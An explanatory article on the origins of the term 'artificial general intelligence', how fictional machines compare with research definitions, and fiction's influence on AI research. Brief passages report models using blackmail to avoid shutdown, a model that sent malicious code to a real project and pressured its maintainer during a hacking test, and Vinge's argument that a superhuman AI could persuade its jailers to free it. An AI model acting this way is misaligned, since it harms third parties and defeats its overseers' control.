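# Artificial general intelligence in science fiction and as a measurable research target

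## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and where did the term come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do, or learn to do, the range of mental tasks that people can. Definitions differ on how wide the range has to be and how well the machine has to perform across it. The earliest known use of the phrase is in a 1997 paper about weapons. A small group of researchers came up with it independently a few years later and made it the name of their field. Companies such as OpenAI now describe AGI as their goal. Most people first encountered the idea in films and novels about thinking machines.

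On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*) and named no test that the model had passed. A week later, the AGI Society, the researchers' own association, reported in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that no generally accepted test exists. What would anyone have to observe in a machine to know that AGI had arrived, and are researchers looking for the same thing that the public expects?

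### The basic terms

Narrow AI is AI built or trained for one kind of task. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do little besides play chess. Some narrow systems look much broader than they are. *Stronger* (Craft, 2012), a master's thesis on the few people then trying to build AGI, gives two examples of narrow AI: Apple's assistant Siri and Watson, the IBM computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, although the public saw Watson as similar to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

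A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. When given control of other software, a large language model can work as an agent, an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. For example, OpenAI says that Astra can lay out a circuit board in a design program or fill in a draft tax return. Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

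Several older expressions overlap with AGI. "Human-level AI" specifies how well a system performs but not on how many tasks, though many writers use it to mean AGI. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), an IBM explainer, equates the two terms by defining AGI as a stage at which a system can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental tasks. The statistician I. J. Good described such a system in 1964 as an "ultraintelligent machine", in a passage that jefftk (2026) reprints in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

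"Strong AI" is the most confusing term because it has two meanings. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what people now call AGI. In philosophy, it refers to a hypothesis that John Searle named in order to argue against it. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, summarizes the hypothesis as saying that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. A machine that did every office job without any inner experience would be an AGI by almost any definition, but it would not settle the question of strong AI in Searle's sense.

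### Generality and performance

Generality is how many different kinds of task a system can handle, which is separate from how well it handles each one. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

Developers train a language model on a single task, predicting the next word in a passage. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, explained to Musser that doing this for arbitrary text requires a network to learn grammar and a good deal about the world the text describes. A user can then ask it for almost anything, including things nobody trained it to do. A chess program gains no comparable range of abilities from learning chess. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI arrived with language models, even though they were clumsy. That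 conclusion follows only if generality alone is enough, and most people who use the term also require competence.

Whether a system counts as an AGI depends on how broad and how skilled it must be, and neither threshold has an obvious place. Suppose one system performs like a specialist on thirty kinds of task and fails completely at ten others, while a second handles all forty about as well as an untrained adult. The second is more general, but the first is better at most of the tasks. At the 2010 AGI conference, Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term, offered a formal definition of the generality of intelligence, as distinct from its degree. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* grades systems on breadth and skill separately. In ordinary use, people now tend to conflate the two. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are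 asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

Researchers also disagree about how broad a general intelligence's abilities must be. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that the computer scientist Pei Wang has kept up to date, lists what people have taken "general" to mean. Critics of the field often attack the idea of a machine that can solve all problems, which no AGI researcher has proposed. The intuitive and widely accepted meaning is a machine that can solve every problem humans can solve. This is also the meaning that makes large language models look like the right approach, and its opponents call it human-centred. Mathematically minded researchers have preferred "all computable problems", which is precise, but the best-known model based on it needs more computation than any real computer could supply. Wang's own work uses a more modest definition,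 in which a general system can *try* any problem it can represent.

Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI must have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience", but need not be able to solve every kind of problem. Read literally, this would include a system that has solved nothing so far, as long as it could learn. A company that points to what its model can already do is applying a different test. Much of the later argument over whether AGI has arrived is about whether the term refers to having abilities or being able to acquire them.

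### From Dartmouth to narrow AI

The founders of AI wanted general intelligence from the start and saw no need to add the word "general". John McCarthy is usually credited with coining "artificial intelligence". He used the phrase in a proposal, dated 31 August 1955 and written with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, for a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. The proposal started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

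The roboticist Rodney Brooks discusses the Dartmouth proposal in his 2018 essay *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*. The proposal aimed to get a computer to use human language, form concepts in networks of artificial neurons, improve itself, draw abstractions from what it sensed and think creatively. An addendum by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon added chess and theorem proving. The budget covered ten researchers. Only a handful of digital computers existed at the time, none with more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory, yet the proposers thought the main obstacle was a shortage of good programs rather than of machines. The proposal did not define intelligence, and Brooks notes that the phrase "artificial intelligence" caught on quickly without a formal definition. The vagueness that people now complain about in "AGI" therefore dates back at least to the introduction of the term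 "AI".

Confidence was still high in 1970, when Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Researchers' daily work was much less ambitious. Early computers could barely take in sights or sounds or move anything, so people chose problems they could type in, such as board games, calculus and logic puzzles. Later they built "blocks worlds", simulated tables of toy blocks on which a program could practise seeing, planning or understanding instructions. Each line of work grew until nobody could keep up with all of them. Planning, computer vision, speech and language, robotics and many other areas became separate fields, often with their own journals and conferences.

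Wang thinks the field largely gave up its original goal in the 1970s and 1980s, when mainstream AI moved to special-purpose solutions, partly because the general problem had turned out to be so hard. Brooks disagrees, saying that all AI researchers were ultimately interested in full human intelligence, however narrow their results might seem. The two accounts are compatible, since Brooks is describing what researchers hoped to achieve and Wang is describing the systems they built.

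By the late 1990s some researchers were frustrated with projects such as Deep Blue. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that they saw such projects as a distraction from the field's original goal, and that "AGI" was an attempt to return to it. Minsky had come to agree, complaining in an interview published in 2000 that AI had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

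### Gubrud's paper on war

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which was unrelated to this quarrel. Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, prepared the paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. It is mainly about how the balance of power would change if countries had factories that could copy themselves. He feared an arms race that would unfold within hours, in which each side would be tempted to strike first.

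Gubrud saw artificial intelligence as a second route to the same danger. He reasoned that people had limited the pace of weapons production during the Cold War, because they get tired, make mistakes, go home at night and sometimes refuse to fight. Computers had made people more productive, but removing them would require "a general replacement for the human brain". With one, a state could automate its mines, factories, aircraft and battle planning together, and could copy the machine as often as it liked without twenty years of schooling for each copy.

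He therefore needed a name for AI that could take over any job. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the brain in speed and complexity, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to imitate the brain or be conscious.

### "Real AI" gets another name

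Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were meanwhile putting together a book of research on machines that could think as broadly as people. Their working title was "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel explained that he knew the title would annoy people, since narrow AI is real too. "Strong AI" was also a poor choice. Its opposite is "weak AI", an insulting label for a program that plays chess as well as Deep Blue did, and Searle had already used the phrase to mean something else.

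Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions for a name, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The name appealed partly because it echoed psychology, where "general intelligence", or the *g* factor, is whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Wang wanted the words in a different order. Goertzel thought the name lacked pizzazz but could find nothing better.

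It is slightly uncertain who deserves credit for the term. In AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel says the idea came from either Legg or Peter Voss, another contributor. Voss told an Intel podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together. Both of Goertzel's written accounts name Legg alone. Legg may well have suggested it and the others agreed.

The participants also give different dates. Goertzel remembers "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001. Wang says that work on Goertzel and Pennachin's book began in 2001, which makes Legg's date plausible, but nobody has produced the email. Goertzel has dated the book to 2005, but the publisher lists the hardcover under 30 November 2006 and the electronic edition under 17 January 2007, with a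 2007 copyright. The 2005 date is therefore a mistake, and citations to either 2006 or 2007 are defensible.

None of them knew that Gubrud had already used the term. Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution*, a secondhand account, dates the discovery to an online discussion around 2005, and Goertzel recalls hearing of it after the book came out. He met Gubrud at the second AGI conference, in 2009, and has acknowledged the earlier use ever since, though he describes it as "in passing". That description understates Gubrud's use of the term, which appears in his paper's abstract and is defined in full.

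### Two definitions that do not match

In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that they were naming a previously unnamed body of work, distinguished by its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence "in the short term". Their definition has little in common with Gubrud's. Loosely speaking, they meant systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems they did not know about when they were created.

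Gubrud asked whether a machine could replace human workers. Goertzel and Pennachin did not mention humans, and instead required certain inner qualities and the ability to learn. A system that could run every mine and plan every battle but had no understanding of itself would meet Gubrud's definition and fail theirs. A machine with the self-control and learning ability of a bright ten-year-old might meet their definition, but it could not replace the people who run mines or plan battles.

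Burnell and colleagues quote both definitions as the history of one idea, but they omit the words "industrial or military" from Gubrud's, which makes the two look more similar than they were. Goertzel and Pennachin concede in their preface that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term" and treat defining it as one of the problems for the contributors to work on.

### From the fringe to industry

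The people who adopted the name had little standing. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". About forty researchers came to the first AGI workshop, in 2006. AGI researchers started their own conference in 2008 and journal in 2009 because mainstream AI researchers did not share their outlook.

Some colleagues found the label insulting. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and is now at the Hertie School in Germany, called it "a pejorative" because it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on limited problems. She pointed out that many of those problems, including game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence. Brooks counted 47 papers in the journal's first ten years and about twenty a year at the conference, and found no system among them that displayed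 intelligence in any meaningful way.

This judgment of the community's engineering is hard to dispute, but counting papers doesn't show how the term spread. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, the London company that Google bought, with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. A profile carried by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, describes Hassabis on a stage by San Francisco Bay in August 2010, starting to tell an audience what he planned to build and stalling mid-sentence before he brought himself to say "AGI".

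The term later became famous mostly through deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, rather than through the designs in Goertzel and Pennachin's book. Wang, who contributed to that book, now finds that many people treat "AGI" and "large language model" as the same thing and have never heard of the other meanings.

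## How does the intelligent machine of fiction differ from the one researchers define?

The thinking machines of fiction are characters with personalities and wishes, while researchers' definitions of AGI cover only what a system can do or learn to do. Four famous machines show what the stories add. HAL 9000, in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a computer that runs a spaceship and kills all but one of its crew. Skynet, in *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, is a military network that starts a nuclear war. Samantha, in *Her* (2013), is an operating system that a lonely man falls in love with. The Minds, in Iain M. Banks's novels, are computers that govern an interstellar civilisation called the Culture.

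### What the four machines have in common

Between them, these stories give the intelligent machine six traits: a moment of awakening, one continuous self, consciousness, its own aims, a body or at least a voice, and competence at everything.

Films often give the intelligent machine a specific start date. HAL went into operation on 12 January 1992. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Musser compares both machines' dates with 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. Only Skynet has a full awakening, since HAL's date is just the day it started work.

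The stories also treat each machine as one individual, even where the technology suggests otherwise. Mission Control has another HAL 9000 on Earth, which disagrees with the one on the ship about a faulty antenna part, and nobody thinks the two are the same character. By the third *Terminator* film, Skynet runs on thousands of servers but still fights as a single enemy. Samantha eventually admits that she is talking with thousands of other people at once and is in love with hundreds of them. This upsets her owner, Theodore, because he thought she was one person with one life.

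Two of the stories present the machine as conscious. A character in *Terminator 2* says that Skynet has become self-aware, and *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009) describes the Minds as "fully sentient". The other two leave the question open. When a television interviewer in *2001* asks whether HAL has real feelings, the astronaut Dave Bowman replies that nobody can truthfully answer that. Samantha wonders whether her own feelings are just programming.

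All four machines have goals and some way to interact with people. HAL wants to complete the mission, Skynet to survive, Samantha to grow, and the Minds to keep their citizens content. HAL has a camera lens and a calm voice, and Samantha has only a voice. Skynet rarely appears on screen and acts through killer robots, and the Minds talk to people through android avatars.

These fictional machines are enormously competent. HAL flies the ship, plays chess, reads lips and comments on an astronaut's drawings. A Mind controls every function of a ship with tens of millions of people aboard, or of an Orbital, a ring-shaped artificial world that can hold tens of billions. When an interviewer asked Banks whether gods would actually be like this, he replied, "If we're lucky," in an exchange that The New Atlantis reprints.

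### Would any of them count as AGI?

Researchers have proposed many definitions of AGI, including three with quite different requirements. OpenAI's Charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as a system that can learn any new skill as efficiently as a person can. Other researchers assess mental abilities separately and require an AGI to match people in every one.

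| Machine | Outperforms people at most paid work | Learns any skill as efficiently as a person | Matches people in every mental ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL 9000 | Unknown; the film shows only the jobs aboard one ship | Unknown; the film mentions one lesson, in singing | Nearly, on what the film shows |
| Skynet | At war and weapons-making; otherwise unknown | Unknown; it learns fast, from an unstated amount of data | Unknown outside strategy and engineering |
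| Samantha | At clerical work; otherwise unknown | Unknown; fast, but again with unstated data | Nearly, though the film hardly tests physical reasoning |
| The Minds | Yes, although the Culture has no money and so no paid work | Unknown; the novels take learning for granted | Yes, and far beyond |

Skynet would meet Gubrud's 1997 definition, which required a machine that could take over industrial and military operations. The Terminator films don't show whether it could also teach a class or run a restaurant. In *Her*, Theodore makes his living writing personal letters for strangers. Samantha, his AI operating system, corrects the letters and could plainly write them, yet nobody suggests replacing him. The film is about a love affair, and little of it concerns how such software would affect employment, which is the first thing an economist would ask.

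Learning efficiency is the hardest to judge from a story. It means how much a system learns from a given amount of experience, not how quickly it learns. Skynet becomes self-aware twenty-five days after it is switched on, and Samantha reads a book of baby names in a fraction of a second to choose her own name. Both could be processing huge amounts of data very fast and learning little from each piece. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher now at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, has this complaint about today's models. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would still learn better than they do.

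The Minds in Banks's novels meet the researchers' criteria wherever the books give enough detail to judge, but they are a poor example of AGI because they are so far above it. Banks's civilisation also contains drones, which are robots with roughly human intelligence, and simple programs that do one job, such as controlling a spacesuit. Researchers would class the drones as AGIs, the Minds as superintelligences and the spacesuit programs as narrow AI. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", which may be why so few writers limit their machines to it.

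None of the three definitions mentions an awakening, a continuous self, consciousness or a body, and none requires the machine to have its own aims. The Charter requires a high degree of autonomy, but a system can work for days without supervision on a goal that someone else gave it. Goertzel and Pennachin's older definition is closer to fiction because it requires some self-understanding and self-control. Gubrud's definition explicitly did not require consciousness. Competence is the only one of the six traits that all these definitions share with the stories, and most of the definitions require less of it than the stories depict.

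A machine that met one of these definitions might still be conscious. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, asked Melanie Mitchell whether machines might develop self-awareness, and Mitchell pointed out that nobody understands how it arises in people. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was much firmer about existing chatbots: "There's no 'I' inside of this." Researchers can measure a system's abilities without resolving that disagreement, which is a good reason to leave consciousness out of a definition they hope to test.

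### Robots in 134 films

Four famous machines might be unusual. Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) made the broadest count in *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*. They found 108 different robots in 134 science-fiction films, counting each franchise's recurring robots once. Of the 108, 74 were humanoid, and 68 of those 74 (92%) could interact with people at an almost human level. HAL and Samantha are in the sample, but the 92% presumably leaves them out because neither has a humanlike body.

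Saffari and colleagues also graded the robots' intelligence on four levels, from a machine that a person operates by hand to one that is self-aware and governs itself. Film-makers showed little interest in the lower levels. The researchers suggest that interesting conflicts between people and robots arise only at the higher levels, which seems right. Films also rarely deal with ordinary engineering problems such as running out of memory.

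The sample has limits. The researchers describe the films as among the best, but a film needed only a score above 5 out of 10 on IMDb. About a third came from the five most recent years and fewer than 6% from before 1980. Nearly all were in English, and most came from the United States or Western Europe. The researchers call the lack of Japanese animation a "huge drawback". Their list of "movies" includes television series such as *Futurama* and *Humans*, and it classifies Iron Man, a man in a suit, as a robot. The study is a reasonable guide to what English-speaking audiences have watched recently, but a weaker guide to science fiction as a whole.

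Saffari and colleagues predict that people who watch these films come to expect fully human-like interaction from real robots. They did not survey any viewers, and they acknowledge that doing so is necessary to test the prediction.

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*, a paper urging researchers to stop making unscientific claims about AGI, that people readily see human qualities in machines and that media images of threatening robots help to make inflated claims believable. One of their experiments shows how easily this can happen. A 2023 paper had caused excitement online by extracting a world map from the internal activity of a large language model, which some took as a sign of real understanding. Altmeyer and colleagues extracted a rough world map from a small, untrained neural network after feeding it blurred map coordinates mixed with other data. The experiment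 shows that such a map is poor evidence of understanding, but it does not rule out that language models understand something. The researchers did not test how much of the original excitement came from films.

In the film study, 49 of the 59 robot servants and assistants stayed loyal to their owners and ten turned against them, which complicates the idea that fictional robots usually rebel.

### Hostile machines and indifferent ones

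Rebellious machines nevertheless dominate public argument. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a self-funded report for a London think tank, complains that critics of AI risk keep attacking the plot of *The Terminator* instead of anything researchers have proposed. Eden had co-edited a collection of essays for and against the "singularity", a predicted turning point in history brought on by superintelligence. Most contributors who discussed the dangers explicitly rejected the idea of a robot uprising and worried instead about machines that would be indifferent to people.

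Nobody has explained why malice or a desire for freedom would suddenly appear in software. People expect an intelligent machine to develop these feelings because intelligent humans have them. A machine without them could still be very dangerous if it had a goal and people were in the way. Eden notes that hunters who wanted sea minks drove the species to extinction without setting out to, and that road builders destroy anthills without disliking ants. In the standard example, from 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

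Good intentions would not be enough to prevent this kind of harm. A machine that wanted people to be happy but did not know what else they valued might keep everybody on hallucinogenic drugs. The Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture are neither hostile nor indifferent to humans, and they monitor every inhabitant to ensure contentment. Readers have to decide whether this is a utopia or a very comfortable loss of control. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* quotes the critic David Pattie on the novel *Excession*, in which the humans are "subsidiary to the main plot", which the Minds conduct "over their heads".

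Eden calls the indifferent machine the scientific hypothesis and the uprising a fairy tale. That fairly describes what the theorists wrote, but it does not show that an indifferent superintelligence is likely. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the idea of AI turning on people in pursuit of its own goals is a projection. He told Stone that people who believe it are giving AI the values of start-up founders, who want growth at any cost. The paperclip machine fits that description rather well, so the indifferent machine may be as much a copy of human behaviour as the hostile one. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, replies by citing experiments in which models used blackmail and other harmful acts to avoid being shut down. He does not regard these as proof that AI will try to wipe out humanity, and he argues that a system could be that dangerous without being self-aware.

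Fiction is also subtler than the complaint about *The Terminator* suggests. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001*, HAL has a general duty to report information accurately and a specific order to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and his crewmate Frank Poole. It cannot do both, but killing the crew would remove the conflict because there would be nobody left to lie to. Each instruction was reasonable by itself, but the people who gave the order did not consider how it would conflict with the general duty. The story is about badly specified goals, and Eden concedes that *2001* and *Ex Machina* portray AI more rationally than the blockbusters do.

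That concession is limited, because Kubrick's film leaves out the explanation. Its audience sees a computer read two men's lips, learn that they may disconnect it, and start killing. Even Skynet, the usual example of a malevolent machine, launches its missiles in *Terminator 2* because frightened operators are trying to switch it off. Some theorists take self-preservation seriously because a machine cannot achieve most goals once it is turned off. Their work has no counterpart to the rest of the series, in which Skynet spends decades hunting down the survivors.

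### How real systems differ

Real AI systems have no equivalent of 29 August 1997. Companies release a numbered model, then a somewhat better one a few months later, and each is better at some things than at others. In late 2025 Bengio told Stone that AI could already outdo people on some mental tasks but planned "at the level of a child", though its planning was improving fast. Because abilities develop so unevenly, he thinks there may be no single moment when AI becomes AGI. If the definition requires every ability, AGI could still be dated to the day the last one reached human level, but by then the system would have been superhuman at many others for years.

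A company runs many copies of the same model at once, and a copy in one conversation generally has no access to the others, so there is also no single continuous self to wake up. Samantha, who holds thousands of conversations at once, comes closer to this than anything in the other three stories, but she remembers all of them as a single person would.

Copies of one model can also behave differently on the same test. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that an Anthropic model called Mythos 5 had sent malicious code to a real software project during a hacking test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted. A film's rogue computer might act this way, but the conduct does not settle whether the model is conscious.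 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

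## Has science fiction shaped what researchers try to build?

Science fiction has drawn people into AI research, given them some of their vocabulary and influenced how a few products sound. There is much less evidence that it has determined how researchers build AI. Ideas have also travelled from laboratories into novels and films, and HAL 9000 is one of the best-documented cases.

### The advisers on *2001*

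Marvin Minsky, one of the four people who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, recalled in Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001* that Kubrick first came to him to ask about computer graphics. Kubrick hoped to use them for much of the film and was visiting the few places that had the technology. He decided that animators did it better, and artists drew the flickering displays on the film's computer screens by hand.

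Kubrick also asked whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky replied that their voices would be very good, but he doubted they would understand much of what they said. HAL appears to understand everything it says, so Kubrick and his co-writer, Arthur C. Clarke, went well beyond what their adviser expected. Minsky had little chance to object. In another Web of Stories recording, he says that Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot and that he knew only that the film would include an intelligent machine. His most visible contribution was a sketch of a pair of mechanical hands for the spacecraft's module. Kubrick built the hands exactly as drawn.

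According to The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, Kubrick also consulted I. J. Good, the statistician who had described the "ultraintelligent machine". In Clarke's novel, the two advisers, Minsky and Good, show in the 1980s how neural networks could be generated automatically, so that an artificial brain could grow much as a human one does. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* quotes the passage and adds that Good later wished Clarke had said the 1990s. The breakthrough was fictional, but Good did expect intelligent machines to come from neural networks.

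### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Around 1960, IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. He told the statistician David Banks that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb had provoked him to write about ultraintelligence. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, predicted that the first such machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". His argument has five steps:

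1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
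5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the film-maker James Barrat points out that people who quote the argument usually leave out its final condition.

The first three steps are sound. If people managed to build the first machine, and it is far better than they are at design, it should be able to improve on itself. The fourth step also requires the improvements to stay large. If each generation's improvement were half the size of the previous one, all the improvements together would add up to less than twice the first, however many generations followed. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his definition doesn't rule out shrinking improvements. New designs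 might also have to wait for slow experiments or for somebody to build a factory.

The argument also starts from a machine well above the level of AGI, so Good needed a separate reason to think that a machine as clever as a person would soon lead to a much cleverer one. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, spending twice as much would probably make it ultraintelligent. In an earlier version, Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with a small lizard's latent intelligence, they could probably build one with a baby's for many times the money, and one with the baby Newton's for a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger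 and more economical one. The step from AGI to superintelligence depends on these cost ratios, which were guesses.

Good opened the 1965 paper by saying that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat found that Good had changed his mind by 1998, when he wrote in a biographical note that the word "survival" should perhaps be replaced with "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

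Good knew that novelists had reached this subject first, and he remarked in the 1965 paper that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. But the reasons he gave were from engineering, and the influences he named to Banks were a psychology book and a machine at IBM.

### Vinge and the singularity

Vernor Vinge was both a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would stop working beyond it. He expected progress to become much faster once something cleverer than people was driving it.

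AI was one of Vinge's four routes to the singularity. The other three were that large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He based his predicted date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and admitted that the prediction could be badly wrong. Some researchers thought single neurons might do far more computing than most people assumed. If so, the computers of 1992 could have been ten billion times too weak, and the singularity might never come.

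Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to feel the effects of the coming singularity. Their job was to work out where technology would lead, and they increasingly found "an opaque wall across the future". Their difficulty is weak evidence for his prediction, because writers may find a future hard to imagine whether or not it is going to happen.

Vinge made better use of fiction as a source of proposals to criticize. Some novels have laws against building thinking machines. Vinge replied that automation gives such a large military and economic advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else built them first. Isaac Asimov's robots have built-in rules, but Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, which would then win. He also doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman machine locked up, because a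 machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that led to its release. Readers can assess these claims about competition and speed without having read the novels.

### What researchers and founders read

Good and Vinge are unusual, but Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard studied a wider group. For their pilot study, *What AI researchers read*, they interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They concluded that literature plays a part in what researchers work on, why they chose the career, how they form communities, how they explain their work to the public, how they think about ethics, and how they imagine technology and society developing together.

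The first two areas bear directly on whether fiction has shaped the field, but interviews are limited evidence. People who enjoyed a novel at fifteen may later remember it as the start of their career, and nobody can say what they would have done without it. Twenty people in one country are also too few to show how common any of this is.

Literature other than science fiction has also influenced AI researchers. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) used Herbert Simon's papers at Carnegie Mellon University to argue that reading literature influenced the life and work of Simon, who helped found the field.

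Several founders of today's AI companies have publicly praised or borrowed from science fiction. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has praised Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as an optimistic picture of life after AGI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ended his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* with a discussion of Banks's *The Player of Games*, whose fictional society has values close to those he was recommending. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, named SpaceX's landing platforms after spaceships in the same novels. His later company, xAI, said it had modelled its chatbot, Grok, on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. These examples concern hopes, names and a chatbot's sense of humour, not methods for training neural networks.

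*Her* is the clearest example of science fiction influencing a product. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that people could talk to aloud, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her". Many listeners thought that its Sky voice sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who voices Samantha in the film. A week later Johansson said that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice the system, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI replied that Sky was another actor using her natural voice, whom it had cast before contacting Johansson, but it suspended the voice. Even on OpenAI's account, Altman wanted the voice of Samantha and welcomed the comparison. The film therefore affected how the company presented the product, but it had no evident effect on the model that produced the words.

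Fiction might also influence researchers without their noticing. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, agrees that ideas flow in both directions and that novelists have inspired generations of engineers. But he warns that fiction can entrench certain concepts, valid or not, at the expense of alternatives. Perhaps researchers aim for a single machine that can do everything because they grew up with HAL. This is a plausible explanation for the goal, but it is very hard to test.

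Science fiction explains researchers' methods less well. Clarke's novel gave HAL a neural network in 1968. The following year Minsky, whom the novel credits with the breakthrough, co-wrote a book on the limits of simple neural networks, and most of the field worked on other approaches for years. The film was just as famous in 1975 as in 2012, when neural networks began to take over AI research, so its influence does not explain the timing. The shift happened then because researchers had far more data, faster chips and public benchmarks on which neural networks beat the alternatives.

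### "Science fiction" as a dismissal

The association with fiction has also been a handicap, since people can easily avoid discussing an idea by calling it "science fiction". In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Good had anticipated this kind of reaction fifty years earlier, writing that his remarks might seem fanciful but that he found them urgent and "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction".

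The Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that a "robot rebellion" was science fiction. Like Eden, it worried instead about indifferent machines, and it said it was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling".

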